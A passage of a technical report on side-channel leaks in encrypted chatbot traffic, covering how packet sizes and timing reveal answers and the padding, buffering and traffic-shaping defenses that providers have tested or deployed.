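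Tests on web browsing suggest that adding more dummies eventually stops helping. *Understanding the Privacy-Preserving Potential of HTTP/2 Against Webpage Fingerprinting* (2026) adapted FRONT, a defense that inserts a random number of dummies at random times. On pages from Amazon, raising the maximum from 110 dummies per connection to 200 cut the best attack's F1 score from 0.36 to 0.18. Raising it to 350 increased bandwidth use further but left the score at 0.18.

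### Why a few points of AUPRC can matter

McDonald and Bar Or summarize their results with GPT-4o mini, a deliberately hard case that was highly vulnerable and resisted the defenses:

| Defense | AUPRC without it | AUPRC with it |
|---|---|---|
| Random padding (Microsoft) | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Batches of five tokens (OpenAI) | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Dummy packets (OpenAI) | 98.1% | 93.3% |

In Microsoft's announcement, McDonald and Bar Or say that padding on Azure reduced the attack to a level they no longer consider a practical risk. This is compatible with the attack still scoring above 90%, because targets are far rarer on a real network than in the test data.

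Suppose a classifier finds half of the target conversations and wrongly flags 0.01% of the others. A defense then raises its false positive rate to 1%, with recall unchanged. Its precision changes as follows:

| False positive rate | 1 unrelated conversation per target | 10 per target | 10,000 per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (no defense) | 99.98% | 99.8% | 33% |
| 1% (with defense) | 98% | 83% | 0.5% |

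The defense lowers precision by two points on evenly mixed data. When targets are rare, it cuts the share of correct alarms from one in three to one in 200. Precision falls much less for an observer watching a small group, with ten unrelated conversations per target, so the defense may do little to protect the staff of a single newspaper.

Differences between models in the main experiment follow this pattern. The classifier scored about five points lower on GPT-4o mini traffic from Azure than from OpenAI. At 50% recall, it raised no false alarms on the OpenAI traffic. On the Azure traffic, its projected precision was 0.4% with 10,000 unrelated conversations per target, which implies about 30 false alarms among some 2,300 unrelated conversations.

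A small fall in AUPRC doesn't guarantee such a large fall in precision. It can come from conversations that the classifier already identified with low confidence, while the easiest targets remain as recognizable as before. The defense would then barely hinder an observer who accepts low recall. McDonald and Bar Or don't report precision or false alarms for any of the three defenses, so we can't tell from their published scores whether padding ended the practical risk. They also say that better attacks could change their assessment.

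### Training the attacker on defended traffic

A defense can also look better than it is if it is tested against a classifier trained only on undefended traffic. If a server adds exactly 24 bytes to every message, an observer can recover the original sizes by subtracting 24. But a classifier trained on the original traffic might fail completely, because the sizes it learned would no longer match. A real observer can record answers with the defense switched on and train on those.

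*Adaptive Traffic Camouflage* (2026), a study of smart devices, follows this rule. It tests each defense against an attacker trained on traffic with that defense, then runs further tests with fresh versions of the defense and increasing exposure to it. For chatbots, McDonald and Bar Or recorded a separate set of padded answers, so they had suitable data for both training and testing. Neither Wei and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues say whether they retrained their classifiers for the tests of padding and dummy packets. If they didn't, the lowest accuracies in those tests overstate how well the defenses work.

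A fair test should also let the attacker use a stronger classifier. Stronger classifiers have made WTF-PAD and FRONT, two of the lower-overhead dummy-packet defenses for Tor, much less effective. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) reports that newer neural networks can identify websites with more than 90% accuracy despite these defenses.

A retrained classifier can also use signals that the defense leaves unchanged. Pouryousef and colleagues removed all 21 packet-size features from their data and retrained the classifier that identifies models. Its accuracy was 95.8%, compared with 95.7% before. They conclude that an effective defense has to change the overall pattern of the traffic, not just mask one feature.

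That result doesn't test padding, though, because the classifier still had the number of bytes in each burst, which padding would have changed. When they removed the burst features instead, accuracy fell to 86.3%. To test padding on these data, researchers would have to change the packets and recalculate every feature. Pouryousef and colleagues leave testing of padding, token batching and dummy packets to future work, and no one else appears to have published a new comparison of the three on chatbot traffic in 2026.

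## What remains visible if the answer is sent only when complete?

Padding, token batching and dummy packets all leave the observer a long sequence of messages to analyze. A service can remove that sequence by sending the answer only when it is complete, a defense known as complete buffering. An observer can still see the total size of the answer and the total time it took. In a 2024 study, an observer could often use those totals to work out which language someone was translating into, or which of two labels a classifier had chosen.

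### What buffering costs and what it hides

With complete buffering, the user sees nothing until the last token is ready. At 50 tokens per second, a 500-token answer takes about ten seconds, whereas a streamed answer might start to appear in under a second. *Sanitize Your Responses* (2025), a paper on stopping models from disclosing private information, describes waiting for the complete text as unsuitable for live dialogue. It also notes that streaming shows users parts of an answer before the service can check them. A service that already holds back whole answers to check them gets the benefits of buffering with no added delay.

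Buffering leaves the answer's total size visible but hides the length of each token, the order of the lengths and the bursts caused by speculative decoding. A long answer still takes several packets, but the network's size limit determines where each one ends, regardless of the wording. The total size can identify an answer if there are few possibilities. For example, if a customer service bot has 50 stock answers, each of a different length, an observer can tell from the size which one it sent.

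For free text, the total reveals much less. Pouryousef and colleagues trained classifiers on only the total volume of streamed answers. These classifiers picked the right prompt category from six options 37.1% of the time, compared with 67.4% when they used all the features of the answer. They picked the right model from ten options 23.1% of the time, compared with 95.7% with all the features. Both volume-only results are still about twice as good as guessing. They are only a rough guide to buffered answers, which the study did not test, because a streamed answer's volume includes a wrapper for every message.

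Dyer, Coull and colleagues (2012) showed in *Peek-a-Boo, I Still See You* that nine known defenses for encrypted web traffic were vulnerable to simple attacks based on coarse features such as total time and bandwidth.

### When a total separates two kinds of answer

Suppose a company uses a model to label messages as "routine" or "urgent", with a short explanation each time. Explanations average 60 tokens for routine messages and 80 for urgent ones. Both have a standard deviation of 10 tokens and follow a bell curve, and the two labels are equally common (all numbers invented). The observer's best rule is to guess "urgent" whenever the explanation is longer than 70 tokens. The share of correct guesses is

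Φ(D / 2s),

where D is the difference between the averages, s is the standard deviation, and Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations above its average. The result depends on how much the lengths overlap:

| Average lengths | Standard deviation | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 60 and 80 | 5 | 98% |
| 60 and 80 | 10 | 84% |
| 60 and 80 | 20 | 69% |
| 60 and 64 | 10 | 58% |

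Delays unrelated to length make it harder for an observer who has only the response time to infer the length. At 50 tokens per second, the 20-token difference takes 0.4 seconds to generate. If other delays vary with a standard deviation of 0.4 seconds, the combined spread is √(10² + 20²), or about 22 tokens, and accuracy drops from 84% to 67%.

An observer can make up for this by averaging over repeated answers. If the observer knows that 25 answers all have the same label, averaging them cuts the spread to a fifth and raises accuracy to 99%. The observer rarely has such a series from a classifier, because it labels each message separately. But someone translating a batch of letters usually translates them all into the same language.

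### Guessing the language of a translation

Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024) tested both cases in *Time Will Tell*. Their observer knows the task, can use the same application, and sees the lengths of the request and response and the time between them. On the researchers' own machines, generation time was almost exactly proportional to the number of tokens, with correlations of 0.987 to 1.000.

The number of tokens depends on the language because tokenizers favor the languages that dominate their training data and split others into more pieces. The researchers used two ratios to describe a translation:

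token density = output size / number of tokens

length ratio = output size / input size

Without streaming, the observer can't count the tokens, but can divide by the generation time instead, since the two are proportional.

The researchers recorded 1,000 translations into each language to learn its typical ratios. They then tried to identify the target language from 50 requests by one user, all translated from English. For the timing test, the client was in Ohio and the server in Oregon. The table gives the average precision:

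| Model | Target languages | Guessing | With exact token counts | With time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower | 9 | 11% | 82.5% | 83.2% |
| M2M100 | 12 | 8% | 77.3% | 75.8% |
| MBart50 | 12 | 8% | 80.6% | 81.3% |

Response time worked about as well as exact counts, even over the internet. But the server handled only one request at a time, so the measurements included network delays but not interference from other customers' requests.

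The averages combine very different results across languages. Precision was 100% for Chinese and Russian on all three models, but only 52% for Spanish on Tower and 34% for Portuguese on MBart50. The attack confused related languages, which have similar ratios.

Precision rose with the number of requests, as the example above would suggest. On Tower, with exact token counts, it was 48.0% with one request, 66.3% with ten and 82.5% with 50. Either ratio alone gave about 70% with 50 requests. Hiding the generation time would therefore leave much of the leak in place, because the length ratio doesn't depend on time.

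### Guessing a classifier's answer

For the second case, Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie used 12 tasks in which the model gave one of two possible labels and then explained it. One task was deciding whether a sentence is a question, and another was deciding whether two arguments about gun control make the same point. Models tended to explain one label at greater length than the other, so the observer guessed the label from the total length, adjusted for the length of the input.

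The prompt also contained worked examples, and these strongly affected the leak. With Google's Gemma2-9B model and three examples per label, the average precision was:

| Explanations in the examples | Precision (guessing: 50%) |
|---|---|
| Short for both labels | 63.1% |
| Long for both labels | 66.7% |
| Longer for the label the model already explains at greater length | 79.2% |
| Longer for the other label | 55% |

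The study's headline figures come from the third row, the worst case for privacy. In that condition, precision on five of the tasks ranged from 72.3% for a small Llama model to 93.1% for GPT-4o mini. An operator could choose such examples by accident, but the first two rows better represent a carefully written prompt.

The researchers then replaced exact token counts with timing. For Gemma2-9B on a local machine, average precision in the worst case fell only to 75.8%, with individual tasks between 43.5% and 93.9%. For GPT-4o, accessed through OpenAI's API, average precision was 74.7%. Time tracked length much less closely for GPT-4o, with a correlation of only 0.370. The time per token varied more than twofold, while network delay varied by about 30%, so most of the noise came from the server. The researchers compensated by regularly measuring the service's current speed, which helped most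 when its load was changing.

Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 changed precision by only about two points, because an explanation can be reworded without its length changing much. The fingerprints from speculative decoding, which depend on repeated wording, were far more sensitive to temperature.

Each label applied to half of the inputs in these tests. As with rare topics, precision would be far lower for a rare label. If one message in 100 had the label, and the observer correctly classified 75% of the messages with it and 75% of those without it, precision would be about 3%.

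### How well do the 2024 results carry over?

Total time may be a poorer guide to the length of an answer today. With speculative decoding, it also depends on how predictable the text is, although Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie expected it to remain roughly proportional to length. Many newer models also write out their reasoning before they answer, often without showing it to the user, so even a one-word answer can take a long time. Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, found that the length of leading models' reasoning grew roughly in line with the size of the problem on three kinds of task. Total time might therefore reveal how hard the question was. No one appears to have repeated the 2024 attack on a reasoning model.

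A November 2026 experiment by Song, Cao and colleagues, *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, found that generation time still tracks output length, but its observer was on the server rather than the network. They studied servers where different customers use separate graphics cards but share main memory. While one customer's model is generating, another customer can notice slight slowdowns in their own memory access and measure how long they last.

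When the researchers fixed the length of each answer and the recordings separated cleanly, the order of answers by duration matched their order by length almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99. When the model decided when to stop, the correlation was 0.71 to 0.80. The full attack worked in six of nine new runs.

The duration could also show that a model had refused a request, but only if its refusals were shorter than its answers. For a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, balanced accuracy was 65% and 82% in two runs, and a third run failed. Mistral-7B showed no signal because it usually answered the prohibited requests at full length. The leak also requires a steady flow of data from the graphics card to main memory, and a production setup based on vLLM showed no measurable leak. Buffering can't stop the leak where it occurs, because the observer measures the generation of the answer,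 not its delivery.

### Making the lengths more alike

One way to protect a buffered answer is to reduce differences in length before it is sent. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie told the model to write a 60-word explanation and tested this on three of the most exposed tasks, assuming an observer with exact token counts. The observer's precision fell from 88.2% to 61.9% for GPT-4o but rose slightly for Gemma2-9B, from 79.3% to 80.3%. The instruction adds no delay and almost no data, but an operator has to test whether a given model follows it closely enough. Using examples with equally long explanations adds no more delay or data than the instruction does.

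A hard limit on length is more reliable but can damage the answers. In the invented example, a limit of 50 tokens would cut off 84% of the routine explanations and nearly all of the urgent ones, so most explanations would be the same length.

### Rounding up the size

A service can also pad each complete answer to one of a few fixed sizes. With k possible sizes, the size of one answer reveals at most log₂ k bits, so four sizes limit the leak to two bits. But two bits are enough to reveal a yes-or-no label, so the choice of sizes matters as much as how many there are.

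Suppose each token in the invented example takes five bytes. If the service pads each explanation to the next multiple of 350 bytes, most routine explanations become 350 bytes long and most urgent ones 700. The observer is still right 84% of the time, although the service now sends 50% more data. Padding every explanation to 600 bytes makes nearly all of them the same length, but the service then sends 71% more data than it would without padding.

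In *k-Indistinguishable Traffic Padding in Web Applications*, Liu, Wang and colleagues report that rounding and random padding can add prohibitive overhead without giving enough privacy. They propose grouping different responses and choosing the padding so that those in each group look the same. This should work better for a bot with stock answers than for one that writes free text, because the operator knows the sizes of stock answers in advance.

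### Releasing the answer at a fixed time

Padding an answer's size doesn't hide how long it took to generate, so the service must also delay the faster answers. In the invented example, an explanation takes 1.4 seconds to generate on average. Releasing every explanation after 2.4 seconds would hide nearly all the variation in time and add an average of one second to the wait. In a general chat service, where answers might range from 20 to 2,000 tokens, a single release time would have to be about 40 seconds.

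A service can reduce the wait by accepting a small leak. *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) describes a system that delays outputs so that their timing reveals no more than a chosen amount of information. A tighter limit makes the system slower. *Predictive mitigation of timing channels in interactive systems* (Zhang, Askarov and Myers, 2011) extends this to web applications, with a system that can use any public information to predict when an output should be ready. Under reasonable assumptions, the total leak then grows only logarithmically. A language model service could base its predictions on the length of the prompt, which a network observer can see anyway, but these studies predate such services.

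For translation, Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie propose equalizing both size and time by matching the longest expected output. They estimated the cost but did not test the protection:

| Model | Extra time | Extra data |
|---|---|---|
| Tower | 93% | 67% |
| M2M100 and MBart50 | about 13% | 108% |

Tower's delay is so large because its tokenizer uses about twice as many tokens for Korean as for the other languages. These estimates use the average length for each language, so covering unusually long translations would require a longer delay.

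### Where users can afford to wait

Complete buffering suits batch jobs, since nobody is watching the text appear. A company that labels 10,000 messages overnight can collect all the results in one file at a set hour. The observer sees only the size of the whole file, which reveals little about any single message. Buffering also suits short classifications, where making every response the same size and having it take the same time might add a few hundred bytes and a second or so.

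Live chat is the hardest case because its answers are long and vary widely in length, and a person is waiting for them. Buffering is somewhat less disruptive with reasoning models because users already wait for the answer to begin. If a model reasons for 30 seconds and then takes 10 seconds to write its answer, buffering extends the wait from 30 seconds to 40. If a model starts answering at once, buffering a 10-second answer makes the user wait 10 seconds for text that would otherwise start appearing immediately.

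## Can traffic be shaped so that little is left to learn?

Complete buffering hides the timing of an answer but makes the user wait for all of it. Traffic shaping tries to hide the timing while the text is still arriving. The service sends data on a schedule that depends little or not at all on the content, and fills gaps with dummy data. Researchers have designed such schedules for web browsing since 2012, and the strictest ones protect well but add a lot of overhead. A strict schedule should add far less overhead for a chatbot because streamed text is so small. However, there appear to be no published tests of the best-known designs on chatbot traffic.

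### Two answers, one pattern

Ideally, an observer couldn't tell apart the traffic from any two answers. Cryptographers call this indistinguishability. Soleimani and colleagues, who inferred private attributes from encrypted traffic, use it as their security standard for language model services.

Such a standard usually takes the form of a limit on the attacker's advantage, the measure that Sun and Xiao used for shared caches. Let V(r) be everything the observer sees while the service sends answer r, which means the size, time and direction of every packet. Let A be any procedure that examines the traffic and outputs 0 or 1. Then for any two answers r₀ and r₁,

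|P[A(V(r₀)) = 1] − P[A(V(r₁)) = 1]| ≤ s.

If s is zero, the traffic reveals nothing about which answer the service sent. If s is 0.02, an attacker choosing between two equally likely answers is right at most 51% of the time. This limit applies to every possible procedure, including classifiers nobody has built yet, so it is much stronger evidence than an experiment in which one classifier fails.

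Soleimani and colleagues found that existing services with streaming interfaces do not meet their standard. They also examined defenses that hide the signals to different degrees, and found that security trades off against responsiveness and bandwidth.

### Fixed-size messages at fixed times

The most direct way to approach the ideal is constant-rate sending. Starting when the prompt arrives, the server sends messages of a fixed size at regular intervals. It fills each message with whatever text is ready and pads the rest with dummy bytes, or sends only dummy bytes if no text is ready. Text that doesn't fit waits for the next message.

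Take the answer "Because they make up everything!" again, with its six tokens ready after 400, 430, 460, 470, 510 and 540 milliseconds. Suppose the server sends a 200-byte message every 100 milliseconds, and 91 of those bytes are wrapper, which leaves 109 for text:

| Time (milliseconds) | Text in the message | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 200, 300 | none | 200 bytes each |
| 400 | "Because" | 200 bytes |
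| 500 | " they make up" | 200 bytes |
| 600 | " everything!" | 200 bytes |

The observer sees six identical messages at equal intervals, which hide the token lengths, the bursts from speculative decoding, and the delay before the first token. Tokens wait 48 milliseconds on average, and always less than 100.

This schedule uses 2,000 bytes per second. A service that sends 50 five-letter tokens per second, each in its own 91-byte wrapper, uses 4,800. Constant-rate sending would more than halve that traffic because tokens would share wrappers. A service that generates tokens at the same rate but already sends five per message uses 1,160 bytes per second, so its traffic would grow by 72%.

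The messages must be large enough to keep up with the model's fastest output. With 109 bytes every tenth of a second, the example can carry about 218 such tokens per second. If the model generates tokens faster than that for long, unsent text accumulates and the user has to wait.

### Hiding the end of the answer

If the server stops sending when the text runs out, the number of messages still reveals how long the answer took. A three-second answer produces 30 messages and a 25-second answer produces 250. An observer can read the same total from a buffered answer.

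The server can hide most of it by sending filler until the number of messages reaches a multiple of L. With L = 100, the two answers take 100 and 300 messages. If no answer lasts longer than 60 seconds, only six totals are possible, so the total reveals at most log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits.

The filler at the end uses extra data but doesn't delay the user, who already has the whole answer. The three-second answer now takes 20,000 bytes instead of 6,000. In a quick conversation, though, the user may send the next prompt while filler is still arriving, which suggests to an observer that the real answer had already ended.

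### The strict designs

BuFLO, a 2012 design for web browsing, sends fixed-size packets at fixed intervals for at least a set minimum time. Juarez, Imani and colleagues (2015) point out in *Toward an Efficient Website Fingerprinting Defense* that this does not hide the size of a page that takes longer than the minimum to load.

*A Systematic Approach to Developing and Evaluating Website Fingerprinting Defenses* (Cai, Nithyanand and colleagues, 2014) introduced Tamaraw to fix this. Tamaraw pads the total number of packets in each direction to a multiple of a parameter, L. It also sends packets from the browser less often than packets to it, because browsers receive much more than they send. According to *Lightening the Load* (2025), which proposes a lower-overhead variant, the padded total is the only feature that may still differ between pages.

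That makes it possible to calculate a limit on any attack. Pages with the same padded totals form a group, and an attacker can do no better than guess within it. If n equally likely pages fall into k groups, the best possible success rate is

k / n.

Cai and colleagues calculated this limit for 800 popular websites, loading each one once:

| Defense | Extra data | Best possible success rate |
|---|---|---|
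| BuFLO | 199% | 41.5% |
| Tamaraw | 199% | 3.4% |
| Tamaraw | 687% | 0.4% |

For the same amount of data, Tamaraw left about 27 groups and BuFLO about 332. But an attack with a low success rate could still usually be right on the rare occasions when it identifies a page. Wang notes that Tamaraw guarantees a maximum recall for any attack but doesn't limit its precision.

Estimates of how much Tamaraw slows browsing vary widely. Cai and colleagues simulated one setting that added 320% to loading times and 123% to the data sent. They assumed that packets could never overtake one another, which may overstate the delay. *WFDefProxy* (2021) built a working version with a higher sending rate and measured only 21% extra time, but simulations of the same defense more than tripled the data. A designer can thus reduce delay by sending more data, but no setting keeps both low for web browsing.

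### The cheap designs

Juarez and colleagues considered the delays of BuFLO and Tamaraw unacceptable for Tor, so they designed WTF-PAD to send every real packet immediately. After each one, the software sets a random timer based on the gaps in ordinary web traffic. If the timer runs out before the next real packet, the software sends a run of dummy packets that imitates a burst of real data. In their tests, this cut the accuracy of the best attack from 91% to 20%, with no added delay and less than 60% extra data.

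Three of WTF-PAD's five designers later worked on *Deep Fingerprinting*, whose neural network largely overcame the defense. FRONT, a dummy-packet defense, also adds no delay, as *RegulaTor* (2020) notes, but newer neural networks have overcome it too.

In both designs, dummy packets can fill long gaps, but they can't spread out real packets that arrive close together. Juarez and colleagues acknowledge that their method hides unusually long gaps but not unusually short ones. If a chatbot uses speculative decoding, the real bursts would remain in the traffic, and the defense could only add false ones around them.

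*Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage*, from September 2026, measures what FRONT leaves behind. If X is the website and Y is the traffic, the paper divides the information that Y reveals about X into three parts:

I(X; Y) = I(X; size) + I(X; direction | size) + I(X; timing | size, direction)

The second term measures only what direction adds once the sizes are known, and the third measures only what timing adds once sizes and direction are both known. The terms therefore sum to the total without counting anything twice.

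The test used recordings of visits to 95 websites through Tor. Sizes revealed almost nothing, because Tor's cells are all the same size. Direction revealed 0.637 bits, and FRONT, which adds dummy traffic, reduced that by 63%. After FRONT, timing still revealed 0.021 bits beyond what direction revealed (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027).

These amounts are far too small to account for the whole leak. Sirinam and Juarez's classifier picked the right site out of 95 about 98% of the time, so it must have been getting more than six bits. The amounts are based on only a few summary statistics of the traffic, which makes them better for comparing the signals than for judging how safe a user is. The relative importance of the signals would also differ for a chatbot, because nearly all the data in a streamed answer flows in one direction, leaving size and timing as the main signals.

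### NetShaper and what its guarantee means

*NetShaper* (Sabzi, Vora and colleagues, 2023) describes a compromise between a rigid schedule and dummy traffic without a guarantee. The system queues outgoing data. At regular intervals, it measures the queue's size, adds a random positive or negative number, and sends the resulting number of bytes. If the queue holds too little data, the system adds dummy bytes, and if it holds too much, the rest waits.

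The random amounts provide differential privacy, a guarantee first developed for databases. If d and d′ are two similar streams of data, M(d) is the traffic the system sends for d, and R is any set of traffic patterns, then

P[M(d) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × P[M(d′) ∈ R] + δ.

The parameter ε limits how much more likely a traffic pattern can be under one stream than under the other. The second parameter, δ, is a small probability that this limit fails, set to one in a million in the tests. With an ε of zero, the two streams would look the same apart from δ. With an ε of 1, a pattern can be at most about 2.7 times as likely under one stream as under the other, so an attacker who began with even odds could be at most 73% sure.

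Each measurement of the queue reveals a little more, so ε grows with the length of the stream. Sabzi and colleagues give figures for video, and the last column follows from them:

| Time watched | ε | Most an attacker could favor one video |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 5 minutes | 8.92 | about 7,500 to 1 |
| 1 hour | 38.8 | about 7 × 10¹⁶ to 1 |

ε rises just over fourfold between five minutes and an hour, a 12-fold increase in time. But by the end of a five-minute video, the guarantee no longer rules out an observer being nearly certain. The odds are upper limits, and real attacks may fall far short of them.

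Real attacks did much worse. Without shaping, a neural network was 99% accurate on 40 videos. NetShaper defeated it with an ε of up to about 1,000, although Sabzi and colleagues say that even 200 is too large for a meaningful guarantee. At the low-overhead settings, users are therefore protected because current classifiers fail. WTF-PAD protected users in 2015 for the same reason.

A meaningful guarantee needs far more noise. For an ε of 1 over four measurements, the noise had a standard deviation of 18 megabytes, compared with less than 0.3 megabytes for an ε of 200. Streams that share a NetShaper connection also share the noise, so the overhead per stream falls as more people use it. NetShaper added about a thousandth as much data as constant-rate sending. That comparison overstates NetShaper's advantage, because the constant-rate system sent continuously at the peak rate for 1,000 clients.

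*Rate-Distortion Function for Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Defense* (2026) works out in theory how much a defense must leak for a given overhead budget. The best defense draws its traffic patterns from a pool common to all content, but favors those that add less overhead for the content it has to send. As the budget tightens, it favors them more strongly, and its choice of pattern reveals more about the content.

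### Two designs from 2026

*Defending against Traffic Analysis Attacks with Flexible In-Network Obfuscation* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents Securitas, which runs on switches and other network equipment. It splits some packets and inserts others, using machine learning to choose the mix. Xie and colleagues report that it reduced attack accuracy by up to 95.89% and used about 43 times less bandwidth than earlier defenses. In tests on the real internet, it added 0.15 seconds to web page load time.

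The 95.89% figure is a best case, and a drop in the accuracy of existing attacks does not limit how accurate future ones could be. The history of WTF-PAD is a reason to wait for tests against attackers who train on Securitas's own output. A defense inside the network also leaves traffic exposed until it reaches the equipment that disguises it.

*PriVA-C* (Ahmed, Sabir and colleagues, 2026) protects voice assistants, which are closer to chatbots because a short request brings back an answer from a server. It builds on fixed-rate sending but changes the rate between phases of an exchange, so it doesn't have to maintain the highest rate throughout. It reduced an attacker's accuracy in identifying the user's command from 89% to 13%. A version that covers only traffic to the assistant's main internet domain, and needs no VPN or proxy, reduced the accuracy to 19%.

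Ahmed and colleagues recorded 100 Alexa commands 100 times each and used existing recordings of Google Assistant and Siri. Guessing among 100 commands would be right 1% of the time, so 13% accuracy is still a clear leak. They also built a working version of the defense for Alexa and found in a user study that it did not make the assistant worse to use. However, the main test was closed-world, as in many website studies.

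### Why text is easier to shape

A constant-rate schedule has to be fast enough for the busiest moment, and most of the cost comes from keeping up that rate at quieter ones. For their constant-rate comparison, Sabzi and colleagues allowed 57 kilobytes every 50 milliseconds for web pages and 1.7 megabytes every five seconds for video. The table sets these next to the example above:

| Content | Constant rate per second | Compared with streamed text |
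|---|---|---|
| Streamed text | 2 kilobytes | 1 |
| Video | 340 kilobytes | 170 times |
| Web pages | 1,140 kilobytes | 570 times |

Web pages need the highest rate because the whole page should arrive at once. A language model produces text at a limited pace, so its peak rate is closer to its average. If the service padded every answer to a full minute, it would send 120 kilobytes per answer, which is within the range of 54 to 147 kilobytes for single web pages in the NetShaper tests. All answers would then have the same total size, which would also remove the 2.6 bits left by rounding.

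Text also avoids two practical problems that Tamaraw has with web pages. The first, which Cai and colleagues explain, is that a proxy can't easily detect when a page has finished loading. A language model's server can detect when the model has stopped. The second is that loading a page involves many requests that depend on earlier responses, so delaying one response delays the requests that follow. A plain chat answer is sent in one direction after a single prompt. AI agents lose part of this advantage because they send new requests at every step and may transfer large files.

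For text, NetShaper's noise would probably hide less than the simpler constant-rate schedule at a similar overhead. By NetShaper's formula, an ε of 1 for a single interval requires noise with a standard deviation of about 5.3 times the largest difference between similar streams. If that difference were only 100 bytes, the standard deviation would be about 530 bytes, more than twice the size of a message in the constant-rate example.

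Even with low bandwidth, the clock must run independently of the model, because a message that leaves late whenever the model is busy creates a new timing signal. Sabzi and colleagues dealt with this by allowing a fixed seven milliseconds to prepare each batch of data and running the separate stages on different processor cores. A chatbot provider would have to keep such a clock for every open conversation. The prompt also needs padding, because its size is visible before the schedule begins.

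All of these savings are calculations. BuFLO, Tamaraw, WTF-PAD and FRONT were built for websites, and the NetShaper tests used videos and web pages. McDonald and Bar Or list constant-rate sending and NetShaper among earlier work, but they tested only random padding, token batching and dummy packets on chatbot traffic. Soleimani and colleagues did study the trade-off for language model services. A direct test of constant-rate sending would need recordings from a busy server, padded totals, and a classifier trained on the shaped traffic.

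## What have providers deployed, and what still leaks?

The defenses providers have announced are much simpler than a constant-rate schedule. Cloudflare, OpenAI, Mistral and Microsoft add random text to streamed messages, which disguises the size of each message but not its timing. The padding also protects only the provider's own connection. Many people use chatbots that another company built on a provider's API, and that company's server can drop the padding before passing the answer on.

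### The measures and their dates

Cloudflare responded to the token-length attack in March 2024. It added a field named "p", containing a string of random length, to every message streamed by Workers AI, its service for running models. In the company's example, " southern" gets two characters of padding and " a" gets 29, so the message with the shorter word is 20 bytes longer. Customers did not have to change their software or switch anything on.

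Cloudflare did the same for AI Gateway, which relays requests between a developer's software and models hosted by other companies. The gateway pads the stream even if the model's host doesn't. But this padding doesn't protect traffic from the host to Cloudflare, because the gateway adds it only after the text arrives.

More providers acted after McDonald and Bar Or began telling them about Whisper Leak in June 2025. The researchers waited until November to publish, to give companies time to respond. They report notifying 28 providers, but only 11 companies hosted the 28 models they tested. They may have contacted companies whose services they had not tested, or counted models instead of providers.

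| Provider | Date | Change | On by default? | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | March 2024 | Random-length "p" field | Yes | Workers AI and streams relayed by AI Gateway |
| OpenAI | August 2025 | Random text in an "obfuscation" field | Yes, but developers can switch it off | API |
| xAI | August 2025 | Not described | Not stated | Not stated |
| Mistral | August 2025 | "p" field | Apparently, as Mistral mentions no switch | Completion API |
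| Microsoft | October 2025 | "obfuscation" field, as at OpenAI | Not stated | Models hosted on Azure |

Mistral's *Changelog* dates the company's fix to August 27 and credits Microsoft's researchers with reporting the problem. McDonald and Bar Or date the fix to September, but Mistral's own date is the better one. Microsoft lists xAI among the companies that have deployed protections but doesn't say what xAI changed, and the August 2025 entry in xAI's *Release Notes* covers only an unrelated feature.

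None of the 2025 measures is described as a change to a web chat, though OpenAI had already fixed ChatGPT after the 2024 attack. Microsoft says it made sure its own language model frameworks were protected, but doesn't name Copilot.

Some providers declined to act, and several never replied despite repeated messages. McDonald and Bar Or don't name them or specify why some declined. Their list of fixes omits seven of the 11 companies whose services they tested: Alibaba, Amazon, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Groq and Lambda. Not all seven necessarily refused, since some may have been considering a fix or have thought that sending several tokens at a time was enough.

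### Seven ways to deliver an answer

What an observer sees depends on the software that generates the answer and on the software that delivers it to the user. In October 2025, Zhang and colleagues surveyed dozens of applications and sorted them into seven common combinations:

| How the user gets the answer | Defense on the user's connection |
|---|---|
| Chatbot run by the maker or host of an open model, such as DeepSeek's | None |
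| API from the same kind of company | One to three tokens per packet |
| ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini chatbot | Several tokens per packet, plus padding |
| OpenAI, Anthropic or Google API | About two tokens per packet |
| Another company's chatbot, built on one of those three APIs | None |
| Another company's chatbot, built on a service that pads its stream | None |
| API run with vLLM or SGLang | Groups that vary with speculative decoding |

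They considered only the third combination fully defended. They based this on how the traffic looked and did not try to recover any text from it.

Other work suggests that "fully defended" is too strong. Zhang, Deng and colleagues could still identify custom GPTs from ChatGPT's website traffic in 2025. Large padded packets can hide the length of a word but still reveal that an agent searched the web and then drew a picture.

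### How an application loses its provider's padding

Suppose a clinic offers patients a chatbot built on OpenAI's API. OpenAI pads the messages it sends to the clinic's server, but that padding doesn't reach the patient's browser. The server decrypts each message, extracts the new text, and sends it to the browser in a new message. Unless the clinic's developers add their own padding, the size of that message again depends on the length of the text.

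With a 91-byte wrapper on both trips, the provider might send the token " they" with 20 bytes of padding, in a 116-byte message. The clinic's server would then forward the token without the padding, in a 96-byte message, which is the size an observer would expect for a five-character token.

The second trip is also easier for most observers in this literature to watch. Someone on the patient's WiFi can record traffic between the patient and the clinic's server, but not traffic between two data centers. The provider's padding therefore protects the part of the route that a local observer can't reach.

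Grouping can be lost in the same way. Zhang and colleagues found that common web frameworks, such as the Next.js framework they used for their test chatbot, passed tokens to the browser one at a time even when the API had sent them in groups. The survey also names commercial medical and legal products as examples of this arrangement, but the researchers did not test those products, and the developers may have added protections.

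Fixing this takes work because the server and the browser must agree on a message format with room for padding. Zhang and colleagues reported that neither Next.js nor FastChat, a framework made for language models, had built-in support for padding. They expected compatibility to be a bigger obstacle than the effort of changing the code, since software written for the standard format might reject an unfamiliar field.

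Mistral's experience supports this to a limited extent. The company warned that its new field could break applications that strictly check each message's format, and that users of one of its software packages might have to update. Applications using its official development kit were unaffected. Mistral made the change anyway, so it evidently considered the disruption acceptable.

### Did APIs have padding in 2025?

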